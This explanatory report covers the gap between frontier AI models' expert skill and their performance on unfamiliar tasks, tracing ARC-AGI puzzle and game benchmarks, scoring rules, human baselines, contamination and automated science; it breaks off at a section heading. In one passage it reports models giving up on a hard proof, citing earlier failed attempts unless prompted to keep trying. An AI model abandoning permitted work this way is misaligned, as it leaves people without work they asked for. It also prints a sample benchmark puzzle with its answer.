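# Where frontier AI fails on unfamiliar environments and everyday tasks, and what that means for automated science

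## What a generality gap is and why it matters for automated science

A generality gap is the difference between an AI model's performance in domains it has mastered and its performance on unfamiliar or everyday tasks that ordinary people manage. Two results that OpenAI discussed in July 2026 show how wide the gap could be. OpenAI credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open for about fifty years. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

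The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. It says that if removing any single line would never split a connected part of the network in two, then one can list loops in the network so that every line lies on exactly two of them. Two mathematical papers, *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) and *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026), have since written up the argument and present the result as a theorem. The puzzle games, by contrast, require no schooling. The 7.8% score is based on how a player's actions compare with a human baseline, not on the share of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

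By the autumn this failure had largely gone. In September 2026 a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under one test setup and 99.9% under another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. AI models were also known for struggling with long video games, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one, Pokémon FireRed. Several of the most famous examples of AI incompetence are therefore out of date, and a claim about the gap means little without a date, a model and a description of the test.

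### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

In this field, a model is a trained neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces a response. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, in which it observes, chooses an action and sees the result. To run that loop, a model needs surrounding software called a harness, which gives it observations, stores its memory, provides tools and carries out its actions.

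In ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model a text version of each screen and passes the chosen move back to the game. The harness behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low score also deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see a list of recent moves with short notes, but not the plans that had led to them.

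A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The field relies heavily on benchmarks because everyone faces the same test and it is easy to repeat. But a score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in, and the two July results came from very different setups. A version called GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the proof in just under an hour with 64 subagents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. On the puzzle games, the model had no tools and a poor memory. These setups explain some of the difference between the two results, but we can't tell how much from the comparison alone.

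### What belongs to the gap and what does not

Researchers often describe the abilities of AI models as "jagged", meaning that the models can do some very technical tasks but fail at some trivial ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. In one question from the paper's test, models must look at a photograph of coffee mugs and count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get questions of this kind wrong.

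Jaggedness is any unevenness in a model's abilities, such as being better at algebra than at organic chemistry. The generality gap includes only shortfalls on tasks that ordinary people can do. Three other kinds of shortfall can look like a generality gap in test scores.

A generality gap concerns how a model performs once it has the relevant information, so ignorance of a fact does not count as one. A model that has never seen a company's holiday policy will answer questions about it wrongly, as would a new employee, but both can answer correctly after reading the document.

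A model can also fail because it refuses a task or is reluctant to try. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland observes that most of OpenAI's prompt for the proof was there to get the model to put in effort. It told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Mathematicians report that models otherwise tend to point to earlier failed attempts and stop. A model that stops for this reason may well be able to do the task.

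Finally, slowness is a matter of time and money. ARC Prize separates the cost of a run from what it calls action efficiency, which is how few actions an agent needs to finish a level compared with a human baseline. An agent that thinks for an hour before each move but learns the game in fewer moves than a person is slow and expensive, but it has no trouble with unfamiliar games.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

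Whether a gap of this kind is evidence about intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the first ARC benchmark, gave one influential definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into it, how much experience it received and how hard the tasks were to generalize to. Under this definition, skill is a product of intelligence, but a system can be highly skilled without being very intelligent.

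He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could have used the same capacity to learn many other things. We can't infer this about a machine, because developers can give it almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and it may still be useless at the next task.

Chollet makes the idea of difficulty precise with a tool from computer science called algorithmic complexity, written H. The complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description that reproduces it. Suppose that a system practises on some situations and then faces a test. Let T be the shortest program that performs optimally in practice, and S the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. The generalization difficulty of the task is then:

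GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T as input, so the ratio measures how much of the test solution is missing from the practice solution. In a game where the exit is on the right of every practice room, the shortest perfect program is "walk right". If the exit is also on the right in the test rooms, the difficulty is zero. If it is instead behind a locked door that needs a key, "walk right" contributes almost nothing and the difficulty is close to one. Nobody can calculate H exactly for arbitrary programs, so the formula is mostly a guide to building tests, which should require something that the practice situations did not supply.

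Chollet's definition has two consequences for the generality gap. First, generality comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of tasks. Even human intelligence is specialized. People are very good at finding the shortest round trip through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. The gap as defined here is measured against human tasks, which Chollet thinks is legitimate and unavoidable. Second, a high score on unfamiliar games is weaker evidence of generality than it seems. Action efficiency counts the experience an agent gathers inside the game but not what the model absorbed in training, which should also count under Chollet's definition.

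His account has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

### Intelligence as breadth

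The main alternative starts from a list of abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten components, each worth ten points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human ability tests. The scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, show a jagged profile.

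| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The table scores knowledge, speed and reasoning in separate rows, so a slow model is not mistaken for one that cannot reason. Both models scored zero on storing new information from recent experience and recalling it later, such as remembering a person's name from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A developer may put an entire codebase into the model's working memory at every session. This works for short jobs, but they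 think it will not work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

Adding up ten scores can hide a complete failure in one domain. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as general, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the domains and compares models under several ways of averaging. The choice of average matters because a single zero brings a geometric mean to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with totals and recommend reporting the profile of scores as well.

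The two definitions can disagree about the same model. Suppose a company trains a model on many thousands of invented puzzle games, and the model then plays new ones well. Under a breadth definition, the model has gained an ability if it passes on variants it has not seen. Under Chollet's definition, the skill may reflect the amount of training rather than efficient learning. Chollet's focus on efficiency better suits the half of the generality gap that concerns unfamiliar environments. The breadth definition's list of what a competent adult can do is more useful for office chores, since they are new to hardly anyone.

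### Three readings of a failure

When a model fails a task that most people manage, there are three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The model may lack the ability. The clearest case is long-term memory storage in GPT-5, whose design gave it no way to retain new experience between sessions, so better prompting would not have helped.

A model may have an ability that a test fails to bring out. Researchers call bringing it out elicitation. OpenAI argues that this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. When it changed two settings so that the same model kept its reasoning between moves and summarized old history instead of losing it, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize later found a large difference in the same direction when it ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

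A model may also have an ability but use it unreliably. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 elementary prompts in groups of four close variants and gave each prompt to the models repeatedly. The five best models reached 100% when retries counted in their favour, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat of every variant. Many of the failures were therefore lapses in something the models could do. The 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliable models are on simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of five models they tried had failed its original version.

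Two experiments help to separate these explanations. The tester can repeat the task many times without changing anything. Occasional success points to unreliability, unless the task is easy enough to pass by guessing. The tester can also keep the model fixed and change the harness, the instructions or the time allowed. A large and steady improvement suggests that the earlier test had not elicited the ability. If the model keeps failing in both experiments, a missing ability is the best explanation, though a different setup could still show that the model has it.

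A weakness of the second experiment is that a better harness may reveal what a model can do, or it may do part of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues would class some memory aids as contortions that cover for a missing ability, whereas OpenAI regards retained reasoning as the normal condition in which it trains and sells its models. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of setup, but holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal one. They disagree partly about what counts as part of the model, which no score can settle. The combined performance of model and harness is usually what counts for judging whether a system can do a particular job, but whether people had to design the harness around the task matters for predicting how the model will cope with the next unfamiliar job.

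### Automated science, and two ways to reach it

The gap makes AI models irritating office assistants, but much of the interest in it comes from a forecast about science. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced the term PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that could take over essentially all of the work that people now do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky chose to forecast when PASTA would arrive because innovation depends on a limited supply of human minds, and PASTA would remove that limit. The definition doesn't specify how much faster science would become, but it does require AI to do far more than prove a theorem from a prompt that people have written.

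PASTA need not be AGI. Karnofsky says it could be a collection of systems rather than a single one, and that "something narrower" than AGI would be enough to transform the world. In one scenario, developers train separate AIs to write papers, design experiments and check for errors, and then train "manager" AIs to allocate the work. None of these systems would have to handle an unfamiliar puzzle game. In another scenario, AIs first acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from a textbook. They then learn scientific work about as efficiently as a person does, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

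Automated science could go around the generality gap, arriving while the gap is still open, if research can be divided into tasks that models have mastered or that developers can train them to master. It would have to cross the gap if research consists in large part of unfamiliar and everyday tasks that no division of labour removes. Models would then first have to learn to handle such tasks roughly as well as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for both routes. They use "Recursive AI" for a system that could carry out all of AI research without human input, and they list it among the kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI.

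If AI systems can go around the generality gap, the share of research they do unaided could keep rising while their scores on unfamiliar tasks stay low. If they must cross it, automation should stall at the parts of research that resemble those tasks, then resume as the scores improve. The gap could also close before automated science arrives. That outcome would be the hardest to interpret, because automating science may have required closing the gap, or the same model improvements may have caused both.

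## Grid puzzles built to resist memorization

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles that test whether a machine can work out a rule it has not met before. Chollet published the first set in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, and ARC Prize released the second in March 2025. Over the next eighteen months, AI models went from failing almost all of the newer puzzles to solving almost all of them. It is less clear whether they became better at unfamiliar problems or just more familiar with this kind of puzzle.

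### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle, or task, typically starts with two to five pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid with every cell correct. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see coloured squares, while language models usually receive rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

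*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. Every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The miniature below follows the same rule. R, B and Y stand for red, blue and yellow, x is grey, and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Pair 1 in   Pair 1 out  Pair 2 in   Pair 2 out  Test in     Answer
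RRR.BBBBB   RRR.BBBBB   YYY.RRRRR   YYY.RRRRR   BBB.YYYYY   BBB.YYYYY
R.R.B.B.B   R.R.B.B.B   Y.Y.R.R.R   Y.Y.R.R.R   B.B.Y.Y.Y   B.B.Y.Y.Y
RRR.BBBBB   RRR.BBBBB   YYY.RRRRR   YYY.RRRRR   BBB.YYYYY   BBB.YYYYY
.........   .........   .........   .........   .........   .........
xxxxx.xxx   BBBBB.RRR   xxxxx.xxx   YYYYY.RRR   xxx.xxxxx   YYY.BBBBB
x.xxx.x.x   B.BBB.R.R   x...x.x.x   Y...Y.R.R   x.x.x...x   Y.Y.B...B
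xxx.x.x.x   BBB.B.R.R   x...x.xxx   Y...Y.RRR   xxx.xxxxx   YYY.BBBBB
.xxxx.xxx   .BBBB.RRR   xxxxx.x.x   YYYYY.R.R   x.x......   Y.Y......
.........   .........   ......xxx   ......RRR   xxx......   YYY......
```

The rule that fits both pairs is to count the holes in a grey shape, find the rectangle at the top with the same number of holes, and copy its colour. In the first pair, the shape with one hole turns red and the shape with two holes turns blue. In the second pair, the wide shape has one hole and turns yellow, which rules out two other explanations of the first pair: that one hole always means red, and that wide shapes copy the wide rectangle. In the test grid, the tall shape has two holes and turns yellow, and the wide shape has one and turns blue.

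### How the designers secure novelty

The designers give every task its own rule so that nobody can prepare for a particular task. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared candidate tasks side by side and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved two of them. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry, and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. Children have most of this knowledge before the age of four, so training on internet text should give a model little advantage.

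ARC Prize also withholds the tasks it uses to score competition entries and commercial models. According to its *ARC-AGI-2* page, the benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one of them public. ARC Prize uses the private set to judge its annual competition, in which programs run on machines without internet access. Companies such as OpenAI don't hand over their models to run on those machines, so ARC Prize tests those models on a semi-private set. It must send these tasks through the companies' own interfaces, which creates some risk of a leak.

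Hiding the tasks was not enough to protect ARC-AGI-1. The best program in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entrants together solved 49%, mostly by brute force. Their programs tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the example pairs. According to the 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, which kept the number of combinations manageable. Four competitions also reused the same 100 private tasks and reported about 10,000 scores on them, each of which gave entrants a little information about the tasks.

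For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the evaluation tasks that the 2020 programs had solved and wrote tasks with more parts. Some apply several interacting rules at once, and some involve steps that each depend on the previous result. In others, the rule changes with context. For example, the colour of a shape's outline decides whether to stack it on the left or the right. The models of early 2025 found keys like the one in the miniature especially hard. ARC Prize found that the models checked such grids for symmetry and mirroring but did not treat the symbols as having meaning.

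### What people score

ARC-AGI-1 had little official human data. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks, and together they solved all of them. A separate study of 1,729 crowd-workers found an average score of 64% on the public evaluation tasks, according to a forum essay, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

ARC Prize ran a much larger study for the second benchmark. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people, most of them at a venue in San Diego, worked alone at computers on candidate tasks. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between a person's results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background.

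ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" score of 100%, which comes from this study. It means that each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, within two attempts each. About nine or ten people tried each task on average, and ARC Prize dropped the tasks that fewer than two of them solved. The score therefore reflects how ARC Prize chose the tasks, and no individual is known to have achieved it.

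The second figure, the average tester's score, was about 60% at launch, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. By another count, testers succeeded in 62% of all their attempts at test grids, including grids from tasks that ARC Prize later dropped. For the final tasks, Chollet and colleagues report that testers solved 66% of attempted grids, or 75% when they group the results by task. The forum essay uses a chart in their paper to estimate an average of 53% or lower on the semi-private set, which is used to compare companies' models.

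All these averages may understate what people can do. The study counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, and the pay rewarded people for skipping hard tasks. But the two-person rule lets in some tasks that most people cannot solve. If only one person in nine can solve a task, a group of nine still has about a one in four chance of including at least two who can. The forum essay also suggests that some tasks may have more than one defensible answer. For these reasons, "easy for humans" describes ARC-AGI-2 less well than the first benchmark.

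### From 3% to above 95%

For years, larger language models brought little progress even on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, when the best specialised programs scored about 34%. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks with six attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates and now puts the second run at $4,560 per task, compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.

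The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model with less computing power for each answer. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 3.0% as of 14 May 2025. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so o3 had shown essentially no ability on the new tasks. It was then far below human performance, whichever human figure one uses.

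The table gives ARC Prize's verified results for companies' models. The 2025 year-end scores are from ARC Prize (2025), and the 2026 scores are from ARC Prize's running list of results.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | not yet released |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | 37.6% |
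| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement software | not given | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The November scores are the highest in ARC Prize's list, which also shows models from Google and Anthropic above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten models scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the few remaining tasks may be faulty or ambiguous rather than merely hard. The forum essay, written after a version of Google's Gemini had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, but GPT-6.2 has done so.

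### What produced the rise

Much of the improvement came from letting models use more computation on each puzzle. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Chollet speculated in December 2024 that o3 searched through many possible chains, each in effect a small program in ordinary language, and used a second model to judge which was best. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. More reasoning is not always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) to reach an answer, while Google's slower Deep Think mode used 138,000.

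The puzzles also suit a more deliberate kind of search, because a solver can check a rule against the example pairs before using it. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a system in which a model first writes 30 candidate sets of instructions in English. If none solves the examples perfectly, the model revises each of the best five. If that also fails, it combines the strongest candidates into five new ones, for a maximum of 40 attempts.

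Researchers call this process refinement, and its effect can be large. The company Poetiq added refinement software to Gemini 3 Pro without changing the underlying model, which raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports the company's own figure of 85.28% on the public tasks, for agents that use Claude Opus 4.6 to write and run code. Gains of this kind may not carry over to unfamiliar problems outside a benchmark, because few of them come with worked examples against which a solver can test its guesses.

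Training on similar puzzles is the other main cause. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, which are meant for that purpose. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, generated large numbers of artificial puzzles and also trained its model further on the examples in each test task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2.

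A large company could take this further. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces its newer benchmark of games without instructions, describes how a model could invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and then train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model would need to adapt little at test time. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with frontier models, by accident or design, but cannot say how much of the rise it explains.

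### Familiarity with the format

Contamination is the presence of test material, or closely similar material, in a model's training data. *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report on that year's competition by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), provides the best-known evidence of it in these puzzles. While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize sent it puzzles as plain grids of numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

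The report concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, enough for the model to recognise the format from the layout of the numbers. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the model had seen any hidden task or its answer, and the report does not claim that it had.

Familiarity with the format could still raise scores on hidden tasks. ARC Prize made the public and hidden evaluation sets similar so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. But this similarity also makes practice on public puzzles, and on imitations of them, more useful for solving the hidden ones. Under Chollet's formula, such practice lowers the generalization difficulty of the hidden tasks because it supplies more of their solutions, even though nobody has leaked anything.

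One rough check for overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of the public tasks instead of general patterns, is to compare its results on the public and semi-private tasks. ARC Prize expects the two scores to differ by less than one percentage point if a model has not overfitted. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists results in which Anthropic's model, at its highest setting, passed 114 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (95%) and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. Overfitting would also make the public score higher, but with only 120 tasks in each set, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also cannot detect practice on imitations of the tasks, which would help equally with both sets.

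### How much a narrow program can do

Another reason for caution is that some of the puzzles do not require a broadly capable system. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, on the principle that a compact description of the data has probably captured the rule. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search, which evolves candidate programs by varying them and keeping the better ones.

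AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks (13.33%). Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost about $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of what NVARC's system cost. Case and Danger compare this result with the top three scores in the 2025 competition, but those entries were tested on private tasks, whereas anyone could study the public ones while building a program. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural network. That system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which is better evidence because the leaderboard uses hidden tasks.

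This score is modest, but AlexNot achieved it with no knowledge of language and no general education. It could not write an email or book a flight, yet it solves roughly one task in eight on a benchmark designed to defeat brute-force search. Success on a given puzzle is therefore weak evidence of general ability. Case and Danger conclude, more positively, that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve problems one has not seen before. Both conclusions can hold, because AlexNot finds rules that nobody gave it, but only in grid puzzles for which people designed its detectors.

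A neural network can also do this without prior practice. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Familiarity cannot explain these successes, because the system had not trained on any earlier puzzles.

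### Hidden tasks still need new rules

One reply to the charge of overfitting is that knowing the format does not solve the puzzle. A model that recognises 3 as green must still work out that holes stand for colours in one task, and that an outline determines the side on which shapes stack in the next. Past scores support this reply. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks had been online since 2019, yet GPT-4o scored only 5% five years later. Cognizant's small network, trained only on puzzles in this format, failed most of ARC-AGI-2. Exposure to the format was therefore not enough to produce a score above 90%. Chollet and colleagues themselves say that reasoning models have made real progress and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know.

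The reply shows that the models can infer rules they have not been given, but not how far those rules can be from the ones they have practised, because every hidden rule combines familiar kinds of elements in a familiar format and comes with examples to check it against. Performance can drop sharply when the format changes. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The strongest models that month scored above 90% on both, so models that do well on the grids do not always fail elsewhere, but their grid scores cannot replace tests on other tasks. ARC Prize now says that benchmark designers who want to measure true generalization must make their hidden tasks different in kind from anything they have published.

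## Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Players can learn how a game works, including what counts as winning, only by acting, whereas the solver of a grid puzzle has every clue at the start. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. By November several models had scored above 97%, though probably in a more favourable harness.

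### What a player sees and does

The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. ARC Prize tells people and models which of these actions are available, but not what they do. The models' instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

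ARC Prize built 135 games. It published 25 as a demonstration and divided the rest into semi-private and fully private sets of 55 each. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine rules introduced earlier.

Like the grid puzzles, the games draw only on core knowledge. The designers ruled out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared each new game with the earlier ones, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Random play should solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, although the designers accept some lucky wins on the opening level.

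ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the public games, code-named cd82. The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. One key rotates the container and another applies paint. The container's direction determines which side receives the paint. To win, the player must recreate the pattern with paint, but nothing on the screen identifies it as the target.

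The game calls on all four abilities that ARC Prize wants to test:

- **Exploration:** pressing keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling:** turning those observations into a rule that predicts where the paint will go.
- **Goal-setting:** guessing that the pattern in the corner is the target.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing a sequence of turns and dips, and changing it if the result looks wrong.

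Eleven people tried cd82 in ARC Prize's tests, and eight of them finished all six levels.

### How the score works

The score measures action efficiency, and ARC Prize calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that an agent completes, let a be the number of actions it took and h the human baseline. The level score is:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one. If two are in the middle, it takes the less efficient, such as the third of four. Only actions that affect the game count, and an agent can reason without limit between them. The paper prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text sets the limit at 115%. The version above comes from *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual harness for such games and uses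 the official scoring software.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very efficient play on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose that a game has five levels and an agent completes four of them:

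| Level (weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished after 250 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 6.46 / 15, or 43%. Completing four of the five levels caps the score at 10 / 15, or 67%, but this score is already below the cap. On level 3, the agent took twice as many actions as the baseline and earned a quarter of the credit. On level 5, ARC Prize stopped the agent at 250 actions, the limit of five times the human baseline. A win at that point would have earned a level score of 4%.

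Originally, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported, and players could score at most 100% on each level. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found a level where an unlucky early choice put the lowest action count out of reach, so one lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone could not match. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline on every level but one would also finish below 100% overall. The changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

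### How people can score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game, prompting them to stop after about 20 minutes. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants received roughly $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished.

As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's human score of 100% means that at least two people finished every level of each game, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize revised or excluded games that didn't meet this standard. An ordinary player does much worse than 100%. ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

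OpenAI's 48% is an estimate of the average tester's score under the efficiency formula. It is higher than the completion rate because people who gave up still earned credit for the levels they had passed. But people also lost credit for using more actions than the baseline. About half of those who completed each level will have done so, because the baseline is their median. OpenAI based its estimate on ARC Prize's gameplay logs but did not show the calculation. ARC Prize released its human logs for the public games, so the estimate probably applies to those, which ARC Prize made easier than the hidden ones. If so, the closest comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol is its 13.3% on the public games, not its 7.8% on the semi-private set.

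A forum commenter, momom2, argues that ARC Prize chose its rules to guarantee high human scores and penalize anything lower, making the result nearly a test of whether an AI matches the best human. This is a fair criticism of the 100% figure, which depends on which games were selected. It is less fair as a criticism of the efficiency score, because the baseline is now the median human finisher and an agent that needs twice as many actions still gets a quarter of the credit. However, because the scores are capped, they don't show how far an AI exceeds human efficiency.

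### From 0.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness

The table shows scores on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes that a model writes.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
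| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first releases after the launch brought little change. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 might have scored higher than the table shows, because ARC Prize had time to test it only at its second-highest reasoning setting. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting and 17.5% at its low setting.

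A much simpler system had already scored higher than the launch models. StochasticGoose, which won ARC Prize's preview competition in the summer of 2025, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried those actions. The launch models were tested on different games, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the result shows that informed trial and error could get through some levels without much understanding of the game.

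### Wrong theories of the game

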